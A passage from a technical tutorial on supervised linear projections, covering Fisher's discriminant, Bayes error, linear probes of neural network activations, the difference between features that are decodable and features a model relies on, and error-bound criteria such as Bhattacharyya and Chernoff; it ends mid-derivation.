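# Supervised linear projections: separating classes and finding what a model relies on

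## Two questions about a direction: does it separate the classes, and does the model use it?

A supervised linear projection turns a long list of numbers into one or a few numbers, so that items of different classes end up far apart. An analyst chooses its weights using examples whose classes are already known, which is what "supervised" means. Statisticians have fitted such projections since the 1930s, first to measurements of plants and later to speech and photographs of faces. In roughly the past decade, researchers have also fitted them to the numbers inside neural networks, to find out what information a network carries at some stage of its computation. The mathematics is the same in every case, but the conclusions it supports are different for a neural network because the network, unlike a table of plant measurements, goes on to compute an answer from its numbers.

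### Features, labels and weighted sums

The textbook example is the dataset in Fisher's *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936), which gives the sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width, in centimetres, of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species (setosa, versicolor and virginica). A flower's four measurements, kept in a fixed order, form its *feature vector*, and its species is its *class label*. The first flower in the table, a setosa, has the feature vector (5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2). Four features is very few by present standards. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) describes datasets with thousands of features per sample, such as word frequencies or gene-expression measurements.

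A neural network produces its own feature vectors by passing an input through a series of layers, each of which turns the vector it receives into a new one. The vector a layer produces for a given input is called an *activation*. If we collect one layer's activations for a few thousand sentences and label each one, for example as past or present tense, we get a table of the same form as Fisher's.

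A *linear projection* replaces the vector by a weighted sum of its entries:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p$$

A flower can be scored by adding up its measurements, with a weight of −1 for each sepal measurement and 2 for each petal measurement. The first setosa in Fisher's table then scores −5.4, the first versicolor 2.0 and the first virginica 7.4. These weights put the three flowers in a sensible order even though nobody optimised them. The weights define a direction in the four-dimensional space of measurements, and the score is the flower's position along it. Doubling every weight doubles every score without changing which flowers are neighbours, so only the direction matters. Two sets of weights give a plane instead of a line, and each further set adds a dimension.

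Weights can also come from data without labels. Principal component analysis, the best-known such method, picks the direction along which the data vary most, as de Bodt and colleagues explain. It does not use the classes, so this direction may or may not separate the species. A *discriminant direction* is fitted with labels so that the projected classes are as easy as possible to tell apart. Fisher's criterion compared the distance between the species' average scores with the spread of scores within each species. Other criteria are based on classification mistakes.

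### How far apart the classes can get

The simplest way to classify a flower from its score is to assign it to the species with the nearest average score. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, applied this rule to the irises with a direction fitted to all four measurements and misclassified 2 of the 150 flowers, both versicolor irises assigned to virginica. One of them, number 84 in the table, has petals 5.1 centimetres long, which is closer to the virginica average of 5.6 than to the versicolor average of 4.3.

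With the two sepal measurements alone, the fitted direction got 30 flowers wrong, mostly because some versicolor and virginica flowers have nearly the same sepal measurements. No rule can separate flowers whose measurements are identical. Mardia also gave the sepal measurements to two methods that can draw more complicated boundaries than a straight line, and a kernel classifier still got 23 flowers wrong and a classification tree 31.

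Statisticians call this limit the *Bayes error*: the lowest error rate that any classifier, linear or otherwise, could reach on the given features. Suppose that of all irises with one particular pair of sepal measurements, 70% are versicolor and 30% virginica. The best possible guess for such a flower is versicolor, and that guess is wrong 30% of the time. Averaging this unavoidable error over all flowers gives

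$$R^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,1 - \max_k P(y = k \mid x)\,\right]$$

where $P(y=k \mid x)$ is the probability that an item with features $x$ belongs to class $k$. A projection can leave the Bayes error where it was or raise it. It can never lower it, because any rule that works from the weighted sum is also a rule that works from the full vector. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real irises, so in practice the Bayes error is something to estimate or bound.

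Mardia also counts each rule's mistakes on the same flowers used to fit its weights, as he notes for the sepal comparison. An error rate measured that way tends to be too low, because the fit adapts to accidents of the sample as well as to the species. The usual remedy is to fit the weights on *training data* and count mistakes on *held-out data* not used in the fit. The difference between the two error rates should be modest with 150 flowers and four weights, but it can account for the entire result with a few hundred inputs and several thousand entries per activation.

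### From taxonomy to neural networks

Fisher's 1936 method dealt with two groups at a time. Two years later Fisher (1938), in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, described the discriminant function as "a unit vector specifying the direction of one population from another", and worked towards the case of several populations, where $s$ groups call for up to $s-1$ directions. C. R. Rao, one of his doctoral students, developed the version for several classes in a 1948 paper on biological classification. *Origins of Modern Data Analysis Linked to the Beginnings and Early Development* (2008) recounts how the method became widely used once computers were available, and describes early neural network research as an early form of discriminant analysis. Engineers then made it a routine step in pattern recognition. Haeb-Umbach and Ney (1992), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis for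 Improved Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, added a discriminant projection to a speech recogniser, with fragments of speech sounds as the classes, and cut the error rate by a fifth on a German task with 12,000 words and by a third on an American test set. In face recognition the same projection is called Fisherfaces. *Automatic Face Understanding* (2021) contrasts it with Eigenfaces, a projection computed without using the identity of each face. In these applications the projection was meant to improve recognition, so an engineer could judge it by the error rate without asking what else the direction might mean.

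That question arose when researchers applied the method to networks themselves. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the practice to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems use to represent words. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the approach to the layers of image classifiers and called the fitted classifiers "probes".

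A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression fitted to a network's activations to predict a label. In Alain and Bengio's version, the probe at layer $k$ computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where $h_k$ is the activation, $W$ holds one row of weights per class, $b$ adds a constant to each class's score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Fitting adjusts $W$ and $b$ and leaves the network's own weights alone, which is why Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. Each row of $W$ is a direction, so the probe is a supervised linear projection followed by a comparison of scores. The label may be the class that the network itself has to output, as it was in their experiments. It may equally be anything an experimenter can annotate: *LPASS* (2025), which concerns language models that read computer code, gives the number of lines in a piece of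 code as an example.

Probes are restricted to linear classifiers because a large, flexible classifier may learn the task itself, and its accuracy then reveals little about the network. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) discusses this concern. A probe should measure how easily one can read the property off the activation, which is different from whether the activation contains the information at all. A layer cannot add information about an image's class that the image lacked, so the Bayes error cannot fall from one layer to the next. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, because the later layers had put the class into a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

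### Decodable is one thing, relied on is another

A probe finds a direction that separates the classes. If the probe predicts a property well on held-out inputs, that property is *decodable* from the layer. Fitting and testing the probe requires only the recorded activations and their labels, so deleting the rest of the network beforehand would not change the result.

One can also ask which direction changes the model's output when we move the activation along it. The table can't answer this because it doesn't include the output. A model *relies* on a feature if changing only that feature changes the model's output. It helps to split the model in two at the chosen layer, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does. The first part turns an input into an activation $h$, and the second part, the readout, turns $h$ into a score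 $s(h)$. Whether a property is decodable depends on the first part and the labels, while whether the model relies on it depends on $s$.

Fel and colleagues give the example of a program that screens résumés. It may encode the applicant's gender, which a résumé can reveal in many ways, without using it to compute the score. In a toy version, the activation has two entries, $h_1$ for experience and $h_2$, which is +1 for men and −1 for women. One screener computes the score $s = h_1$, and another computes $s = h_1 + 0.5\,h_2$. Given the same résumés, the two produce identical activations, so a gender probe finds the same direction in both and is always right. More labelled résumés or a better probe would not help to tell the screeners apart. Changing $h_2$ from −1 to +1 while holding $h_1$ fixed does, because it leaves the first score unchanged and raises the second by 1.

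Fel and colleagues point out that an outside judge reading a résumé can see that it mentions gender, but not whether the model's score depends on it. Finding out requires changing the feature, in the résumé or in the activation, and then running the rest of the model.

In real networks, too, a probe can decode a property that the model doesn't need. In a study that Belinkov reviews, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so that the property could not help a model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained models' activations. High probe accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on a property. The study doesn't show that models usually ignore decodable features, and in other experiments from the same review, changing activations with the help of a probe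 did change how a language model handled grammatical agreement.

Low probe accuracy is also weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature, because the model can rely on a feature that no linear probe reads well. Suppose the first two entries of an activation have the same sign for one class and opposite signs for the other. No weighted sum with a single cut-off fully separates these classes, but the sign of the entries' product does, and later layers can compute something like a product. Fel and colleagues describe such a case in networks trained against a probe, where a concept stops being linearly readable but persists in a nonlinear code that the model still uses.

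Which of the two questions matters depends on the purpose. Someone building an alarm for harmful requests needs a direction that reliably separates them from harmless ones, and may not care whether the model uses it. An employer who has to show that a résumé screener ignores gender needs to know whether the model relies on gender, and a gender probe with 99% accuracy does not establish that. According to Belinkov, early work on probing largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds, and a plot of two well-separated clouds of points can still give that impression. A reader who keeps the questions separate can consider whether the gap would hold up on new data, and whether it reflects the labelled property or something correlated with it. The same reader can also tell when a claim about what the model uses needs an experiment on the model that nobody has run.

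## Fisher's discriminant and the error it minimises

The weights −1 and 2 put three irises in a sensible order, but nobody chose them to separate species. In 1936, Fisher asked which weights would maximise the difference between two species' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a species. The standard deviation matters because a one-centimetre difference between averages separates two species almost perfectly if flowers of the same species differ by a millimetre or two, but hardly at all if they differ by three centimetres. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the ratio.

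Mardia points out that Fisher posed this question without assuming a distribution for the measurements. We need one only to work out how many flowers the resulting score will misclassify.

### From a ratio to a formula

Write $w$ for the list of weights, $w^\top x$ for the weighted sum of an item's features, and $\delta$ for the difference of means, the vector from one class's average to the other's. The two average scores then differ by $w^\top\delta$. The spread of the scores depends on how much each feature varies within a class and on how the features vary together. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds this information, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. The variance of the score is $w^\top\Sigma w$, which for two features is

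$$w_1^2\,\mathrm{var}(x_1) + w_2^2\,\mathrm{var}(x_2) + 2w_1w_2\,\mathrm{cov}(x_1,x_2)$$

The last term can be negative, so adding a feature to the sum can make the score less noisy.

Fisher's ratio, squared, is $(w^\top\delta)^2 / (w^\top\Sigma w)$. Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, gives the form that most textbooks use:

$$J(w) = \frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}, \qquad S_B = \sum_k N_k (m_k - \bar m)(m_k - \bar m)^\top, \qquad S_W = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i - m_k)(x_i - m_k)^\top$$

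Here $N_k$ is the number of items in class $k$, $m_k$ is their average and $\bar m$ is the overall average. The between-class scatter $S_B$ measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and the within-class scatter $S_W$ measures how far items lie from their own class average. With two classes, $S_B$ reduces to $\frac{N_1N_2}{N}\delta\delta^\top$, and $S_W$ is the sample estimate of $\Sigma$ times a constant, so $J$ is again the squared ratio, up to a constant factor.

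To maximise $J$, fix the length of $w$ so that $w^\top S_W w = 1$ and maximise the numerator. Setting the derivative to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, gives

$$S_B\, w = \lambda\, S_W\, w$$

Mathematicians call this a generalised eigenproblem. Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ shows that $\lambda$ equals $J(w)$, so the best direction is the solution with the largest $\lambda$. With two classes it takes one more step to find. The left-hand side is $\frac{N_1N_2}{N}\,\delta\,(\delta^\top w)$, and since $\delta^\top w$ is a single number, this vector points along $\delta$ whatever $w$ is. The right-hand side must point the same way, which means that

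$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The formula is still commonly used. *FisherDistill* (2026) derives it in the same way to find the direction that separates the features of real samples from those of model-generated samples.

If the features are uncorrelated within classes, multiplying $\delta$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each feature's mean difference by its variance, so noisy features get less weight. If they are correlated, each weight also depends on the other features. Whitening the data, which means multiplying it by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, stretches and squeezes the space so that each class's elongated cloud of points becomes round. The best direction for separating two round clouds of the same size is the line joining their centres, and projecting onto that line is the same as weighting the original features by $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

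### Why the direction minimises error for Gaussian classes

Suppose now that the two classes are equally common and that each has a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several features, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Any weighted sum of the features is then Gaussian within each class, with variance $w^\top\Sigma w$ in both. The best cut-off lies midway between the two average scores, and the rule misclassifies an item if its score strays from its class average by more than half the gap in the wrong direction. *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results* (2011) works through this calculation for an arbitrary direction. The error is

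$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|w^\top\delta|}{2\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. The fraction inside is half of Fisher's ratio. A direction with a larger ratio always has a smaller error, so for these classes maximising $J$ and minimising classification error are the same problem. Putting $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$ into the formula gives

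$$\text{error} = \Phi(-\Delta/2), \qquad \Delta^2 = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The Mahalanobis distance $\Delta$ is the gap between the class averages along the discriminant direction, measured in within-class standard deviations. The error is 30.9% at a distance of 1, 15.9% at 2, and 2.3% at 4.

So far the argument has compared only weighted sums with a single cut-off. A curved boundary through the full feature space might still do better, and to rule it out we need the probabilities themselves. The best guess for an item $x$ is the class under which $x$ is more probable, and for Gaussian classes the logarithm of the two densities' ratio is

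$$\log\frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x)} = \tfrac12 (x-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_1) - \tfrac12 (x-\mu_2)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_2) = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\left(x - \tfrac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\right)$$

with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ the class means and $\delta = \mu_2 - \mu_1$. The quadratic term $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ appears once with each sign and cancels because the classes share $\Sigma$. What remains is a weighted sum with Fisher's weights. The error $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$ is therefore the Bayes error, as *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) states, and replacing thousands of features by this one score costs nothing.

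If one class is more common than the other, the score includes the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, as *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) shows. This term shifts the cut-off but not the direction. Unequal covariances are a more serious problem because the quadratic terms no longer cancel, so projecting onto a single direction generally loses some information about the class.

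Mardia tested the irises and found that the skewness and kurtosis of each species were compatible with a Gaussian distribution at the 5% level. With only 50 flowers per species, the test could easily miss mild departures, and it doesn't check whether the species share a covariance matrix.

### A feature with identical class means

Suppose two classes are measured on two features. Class 1 has its mean at (0, 0) and class 2 at (1, 0), so $\delta = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The second feature has the same distribution in both classes, so it cannot separate them on its own. With the first feature alone, $\Delta = 1$ and the error is 30.9%.

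Fisher's formula nonetheless puts a substantial weight on the second feature:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{1-0.8^2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.78\\-2.22\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The score $x_1 - 0.8x_2$ has the same gap of 1 between the class averages as $x_1$. But its variance is $1 + 0.64 - 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36$ instead of 1, because subtracting the second feature cancels noise the two features share. The gap is now 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations, and the error falls to $\Phi(-0.83)$, or 20.2%.

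For an item with features (0.7, 1.0), the first feature alone gives a 55% probability of class 2. But the second feature is one standard deviation above average, and such items tend to have a high first feature in either class. The probability of class 2 given both features is only 16%.

For a general correlation $\rho$, the example has $\Delta^2 = 1/(1-\rho^2)$. A correlation of 0.5 barely helps, leaving the error at 28.2%, while a correlation of 0.95 reduces it to 5.5%. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) compares Fisher's discriminant with a rule that ignores correlations and finds the same tendency with many features. As the correlation approaches 1, Fisher's error goes to zero while the other rule's error rises.

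Ignoring correlations is harmless only when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that it points along one of the axes of the elongated clouds. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* also identifies this special case. In the two-feature example, those axes are the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). With the means still one unit apart, the error would be 35.5% if they were separated along (1, 1), where the clouds are longest, and 13.2% if they were separated along (1, −1), where the clouds are narrowest. In both cases the difference of means would be the best direction.

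A feature can also get no weight even though its average differs between the classes. Cai and Liu (2011), in *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis*, note that if $\delta$ equals the first column of $\Sigma$, then $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$. For two features with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, this happens when the class averages differ by 1 on the first feature and 0.8 on the second. The second feature then separates the classes fairly well on its own but adds nothing once the first is known.

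### The direction of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) also uses a covariance matrix, but computes it over all the items together, ignoring class. In the two-feature example, with equally common classes, this total covariance is $\Sigma + \frac14\delta\delta^\top$. Its leading direction is about (1, 0.86), close to the long axis of the two clouds. Classifying items by their position along this direction gives an error of 38.8%, worse than using the first feature alone. Using the other principal component, which PCA would discard when reducing the data to one dimension, gives an error of 23.9%.

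How well the leading principal components separate classes depends on the data. In *Geometric Dimensionality Reduction for Subsequent Classification*, Vogelstein, Bridgeford and colleagues (2017) simulated Gaussian classes with 1,000 features. Projecting onto the leading principal components was close to optimal when the class means differed along the direction of greatest variance, but did worse when they differed perpendicular to it.

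### Least squares finds the same direction

Ordinary regression also gives Fisher's direction. If every item in one class has the label +1 and every item in the other has −1, fitting a weighted sum plus a constant to these labels by minimising the squared differences gives weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, with $\Sigma$ estimated from the sample.

The proof is short. After subtracting the averages, the regression weights satisfy

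$$(S_W + S_B)\, w = c\,\delta$$

for some constant $c$. The matrix on the left is the total scatter, and the right-hand side is a multiple of $\delta$ because the labels take only two values. As before, $S_B w$ is itself a multiple of $\delta$. Moving it to the right leaves $S_W w$ proportional to $\delta$, which is Fisher's solution.

Fisher pointed out this link in 1936 and returned to it in 1938, using the labels $N_2/N$ and $-N_1/N$, which average zero over the dataset and differ by one. Treder shows that the directions agree whichever two numbers are used as labels and whatever the class proportions. These choices and proportions can affect the constant, and unless the classes are equally large, the regression's cut-off is not midway between the average scores. A linear probe fitted by least squares to a two-valued label is therefore Fisher's discriminant, possibly with a different cut-off.

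Treder uses the link to speed up cross-validation, in which an analyst repeatedly holds out part of the data, refits the weights on the rest and tests them on the held-out part. A least-squares formula gives the held-out predictions from a single fit, and he found it up to 10,000 times faster than refitting, depending on the numbers of features and samples.

The link also lets us convert between $\Delta$ and the $R^2$ that regression users report, which is the fraction of the labels' variance that the fit accounts for. For equally common classes, $R^2 = \Delta^2/(\Delta^2+4)$ in the whole population. In the two-feature example $R^2$ is only 0.41, even though the score classifies four in five items correctly.

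### Other ways to choose the direction

The difference of means uses $\delta$ itself as the direction. Among weight vectors of the same length, the one along $\delta$ puts the class averages farthest apart, and computing $\delta$ takes only two averages and a subtraction. Fisher's discriminant also requires a covariance matrix, which contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers for activations with 4,096 entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of features.

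Fisher's rule and the difference of means are two ends of a continuum. Many analysts add a penalty $\gamma$ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix before inverting it, which gives $w \propto (\Sigma + \gamma I)^{-1}\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) notes that shrinking the penalty to zero recovers Fisher's rule, while letting it grow without limit leads to the difference of means. The penalty is useful when $\Sigma$ has to be estimated, but it only makes the rule worse when $\Sigma$ is known exactly, as in the two-feature example.

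Logistic regression, the usual choice for linear probes, models the probability of each class as a function of the score $w^\top x + b$ and picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most probable. It doesn't compute averages or covariances. With labels $y = \pm1$, each item adds $\log(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x+b)})$ to the quantity being minimised, which is close to zero for items well on the correct side. Under least squares, an item with label 1 and score 5 adds $(5-1)^2 = 16$ even though it is safely classified, so a few extreme items on the correct side can pull the direction away from one that separates the classes well where they meet.

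A linear support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary with a wide margin, a strip on either side that is kept mostly empty. It minimises the loss $\max(0,\, 1 - y(w^\top x+b))$ over the items, plus a penalty on the length of $w$. Items on the correct side and beyond the margin have zero loss, so only those near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine the direction.

| Fitting rule | What the fit optimises | Direction in the two-feature example | Error |
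|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Distance between class averages | (1, 0) | 30.9% |
| Fisher with penalty $\gamma = 1$ | Fisher's ratio, with extra variance added to each feature | (1, −0.4) | 24.4% |
| Fisher, least squares | Fisher's ratio; squared error on the labels | (1, −0.8) | 20.2% |
| Logistic regression | Probability of the observed labels | (1, −0.8) | 20.2% |
| Linear SVM | Wide margin with few violations | (1, −0.8) | 20.2% |

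The table assumes unlimited data, and the last three rows then agree because of a symmetry. After whitening, the two round clouds are symmetric about the line through their centres, so a direction tilted to one side of that line has the same average loss as its mirror image. Since these loss functions are convex, the average of the two tilted directions does at least as well, and it lies on the line, which is Fisher's direction. The SVM's penalty on the length of $w$ disturbs the symmetry, but its influence fades as the number of items grows.

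With finite data the directions scatter a little. Zhang (2026), in *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*, drew 100 items from each of two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and found logistic regression 2.4° away from Fisher's direction and the SVM 2.7° away. The class means were (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the correlation was 0.5. If the features also had equal variances, the test was an easy one, because $\delta$ was then an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and the plain difference of means pointed the same way as Fisher's direction. In Zhang's other simulation, the covariances were unequal and one class was four times as large as the other. Fisher's direction was 11.1° from the one that best ranks the two classes' items, while logistic regression and the SVM were within 0.5° of that best direction.

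### More than two classes

The criterion $J$ and the generalised eigenproblem carry over to $K$ classes, but the eigenproblem can now have several solutions with $\lambda$ above zero. The deviations of the $K$ class averages from the overall average, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so at most $K-1$ of them are independent. The rank of $S_B$, and so the number of these solutions, is therefore at most $K-1$, or the number of features if that is smaller. *On the trace ratio method and Fisher's discriminant analysis* (2022) describes the solutions as a sequence in which the first maximises $J$ and each later one maximises $J$ among the directions whose scores are uncorrelated, within classes, with the earlier scores.

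With three iris species, there can be two discriminant directions. According to Mardia, Fisher got round the two-group limit of his 1936 method by using a hypothesis from genetics that versicolor's averages should lie two thirds of the way from setosa's to virginica's. This hypothesis fixed in advance how to combine the three species' averages into one difference vector, which could replace $\delta$. The resulting direction misclassifies two flowers, the same number as the first solution of the eigenproblem.

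*A New Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis Method and Its Applications* (2015) explains why keeping all $K-1$ directions loses no classification accuracy when the classes are Gaussian, equally common and share a covariance. After whitening, the best rule assigns an item to the class with the nearest average. The $K$ averages lie in a flat space of at most $K-1$ dimensions. An item's distance from that space adds the same amount to its squared distance from every average, so ignoring it doesn't change which average is nearest.

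In *GO-LDA*, Liu, Cai and Niranjan (2023) object that the later directions are not perpendicular to the first and can fail to separate classes that another direction would. They construct perpendicular directions one at a time, continue past $K-1$, and report higher accuracy on a range of benchmarks. Extra directions cannot help when the Gaussian assumptions hold and the covariance is known, so these gains suggest that the benchmark data violate the assumptions, or that the usual directions, being estimated from samples, missed information that the extra ones recovered.

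Trouble of a different kind arises, even with ideal Gaussian classes, when an analyst keeps fewer than $K-1$ directions, for example to draw a two-dimensional plot of ten classes. The numerator of $J$ is a sum over pairs of classes:

$$w^\top S_B\, w = \frac1N \sum_{i<j} N_iN_j \left(w^\top(m_i - m_j)\right)^2$$

With two classes, the criterion has one term, the squared distance between the class means, and increasing it always lowers the error. With more classes, a projection that increases one pair's term may reduce another's, and squaring gives the most distant pairs the most weight. Moving two classes from 6 to 10 standard deviations apart raises their squared distance from 36 to 100, but barely reduces the error between them, which was already about 0.1%. *Multiclass linear dimension reduction by weighted pairwise Fisher criteria* (Loog, Duin and Haeb-Umbach, 2001) attributes this problem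 to weighting class pairs by the distance between their means.

With three classes, Fisher's first direction can fail to separate two of them. Suppose the classes are equally common, the within-class covariance is the identity matrix, and the averages are A = (0, 1), B = (0, −1) and C = (10, 0). On the horizontal axis, the squared distances between the projected averages are 0 for A and B, 100 for A and C, and 100 for B and C. No direction has a larger total than these 200, so the horizontal axis is Fisher's first direction. But A and B overlap completely on it, so half of their items are misclassified and the overall error is 33.3%.

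Projecting onto (0.6, 0.8) instead moves the averages to 0.8, −0.8 and 6, and the squared distances between them total only about 76. With cut-offs midway between neighbouring averages, the error is 14.4%. Both the Fisher score and the error are less than half what they were for the previous direction. The error is lower because C was much farther from A and B than necessary, and this direction trades some of that distance for more separation between A and B. Keeping both dimensions would reduce the error to 10.6%.

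Loog and colleagues change the weighting function so that distant pairs of classes no longer dominate. *Pareto Discriminant Analysis* describes the same overlap between neighbouring classes, and proposes increasing every pairwise distance at once rather than increasing their sum.

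## Projections fitted directly to classification error

Loog and colleagues brought Fisher's criterion closer to the error rate by changing how much each pair of classes counts, but the criterion still measures distances between class averages. If the aim is to classify items correctly, it seems more sensible to look for the projection that leads to the fewest errors.

Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting many weights at once, can't directly minimise the number of mistakes a projection makes on the training data. The method repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces a quantity fastest, which it finds from the gradient. Tilting the projection slightly usually leaves every item on the same side of the cut-off, so the number of mistakes doesn't change and the gradient is zero. At a few particular angles, an item crosses the cut-off and the count jumps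 by one. *Discriminative Feature Extraction* (Katagiri, Juang and Biem, 1992) describes the result as a surface made of steps. It adds that simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, would find the lowest step if it could run for ever.

The Bayes error of the projected classes does change smoothly with the weights, but it is an integral:

$$R^*(w) = 1 - \int \max_k\, \pi_k\, p_k(z)\, dz$$

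Here $\pi_k$ is the frequency of class $k$ and $p_k(z)$ is the density of its scores. The class with the largest term under the integral changes with $z$. In *Two-dimensional Bhattacharyya bound linear discriminant analysis with its applications*, Guo, Bai and colleagues (2020) call the calculation very difficult in general. But in *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Boonstra, Kim and Young (2025) give a closed form for two Gaussian classes projected onto one direction, even when their scores have different variances.

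### Two classes with the same average

Fisher's criterion can fail completely in that case. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes both average zero on two independent features. Both classes have variance 1 on the first feature, but on the second, class 1 has variance 1 and class 2 has variance 9. Since $\delta = 0$, Fisher's ratio is zero in every direction and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is the zero vector.

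The second feature is informative all the same, because values far from zero mostly come from class 2. The two densities are equal where

$$e^{-z^2/2} = \tfrac13\, e^{-z^2/18}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac94 \ln 3} = \pm 1.57$$

The best rule assigns items between these two cut-offs to class 1 and all others to class 2. It misclassifies 11.6% of class 1 and 40.0% of class 2, for an overall error of 25.8%. The first feature has the same distribution in both classes and is independent of the second, so 25.8% is also the Bayes error for the two features together. Projecting onto the diagonal (1, 1) gives an error of 31.5%, and projecting onto the first feature gives 50%.

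The rule here is nonlinear, although it is applied to the score from a linear projection. With a single cut-off at 1.57, the error on the second feature is 37.9%, because the cut-off misclassifies the lower tail of class 2. Logistic regression and the linear SVM don't find even this cut-off. Both have convex losses whose gradients at zero weights depend only on the class averages. These averages are equal, so zero weights minimize both losses.

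### Bounds on the Bayes error

One way round the integral is to minimise something that is always at least as large as the error and easier to calculate. With two classes, the best rule's error is the integral of the smaller of $\pi_1p_1$ and $\pi_2p_2$. The smaller of two positive numbers $a$ and $b$ is never more than $a^s b^{1-s}$ for any $s$ between 0 and 1, so

$$R^* \le \pi_1^s\, \pi_2^{1-s} \int p_1^s\, p_2^{1-s}\, dz$$

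This is the Chernoff bound, and setting $s = \frac12$ gives the Bhattacharyya bound. For Gaussian classes, the integral at $s = \frac12$ equals $e^{-d_B}$. Herrera-Esposito and Burge (2025), in *Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis*, give the Bhattacharyya distance $d_B$ as

$$d_B = \tfrac18\, \delta^\top \bar\Sigma^{-1}\delta + \tfrac12 \log \frac{\det \bar\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_1 \det\Sigma_2}}, \qquad \bar\Sigma = \tfrac12(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)$$

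The first term is Fisher's ratio squared and divided by 8. The second is zero if the covariances are equal and positive otherwise, so the bound accounts for differences in spread. In the equal-means example, $d_B = 0.255$ for the second feature, so the error using that feature is at most 38.7%. The best choice of $s$ lowers the bound to 37.7%, still well above the true error of 25.8%.

A loose bound does harm when it ranks projections in the wrong order, as it sometimes does. A third, independent feature with variance 1 in both classes and class averages 1.35 apart has an error of 25.0% on its own and a Bhattacharyya bound of 39.8%. An analyst who uses the bound to choose a single feature will keep the second, whose bound is lower than the third's but whose error is higher.

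Maximising $d_B$ over projections generally takes a numerical search. Loog and Duin (2002), in *Non-iterative heteroscedastic linear dimension reduction for two-class data; from Fisher to Chernoff*, replaced the search with an eigenvalue calculation, and in 2004 they extended it to more than two classes under the name of the Chernoff criterion. For two classes, one first whitens the data so that the average within-class covariance $\pi_1\Sigma_1 + \pi_2\Sigma_2$ becomes the identity. The directions to keep are then the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of

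$$M = \delta\delta^\top - \frac{1}{\pi_1\pi_2}\left(\pi_1 \log \Sigma_1 + \pi_2 \log \Sigma_2\right)$$

where the logarithm of a matrix has the same eigenvectors as the matrix and the logarithms of its eigenvalues. If the covariances are equal, both logarithms vanish and only Fisher's direction is left. In the equal-means example, whitening turns the variances of 1 and 9 into 0.2 and 1.8, and $M$ has eigenvalue 0 for the first feature and 2.04 for the second. So the method finds the right direction without iterating. It can also return several directions for two classes, where Fisher's criterion stops at one.

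$M$ gives the exact Chernoff distance only in the full space. After a projection, the logarithm of the projected covariance generally differs from the projected logarithm of the original covariance, so the leading eigenvectors do not necessarily maximise the distance between the projected classes.

Chen and Kortje (2024), in *Divergence Maximizing Linear Projection for Supervised Dimension Reduction*, use another stand-in for error, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the two densities for items drawn from one of the classes. If the means are equal, the solution comes from the generalised eigenproblem $\Sigma_2 v = \lambda\Sigma_1 v$. Each $\lambda$ is the ratio of the two classes' variances along $v$, and the best directions have the largest values of

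$$g(\lambda) = \tfrac12\left(\ln\lambda - 1 + \tfrac1\lambda\right)$$

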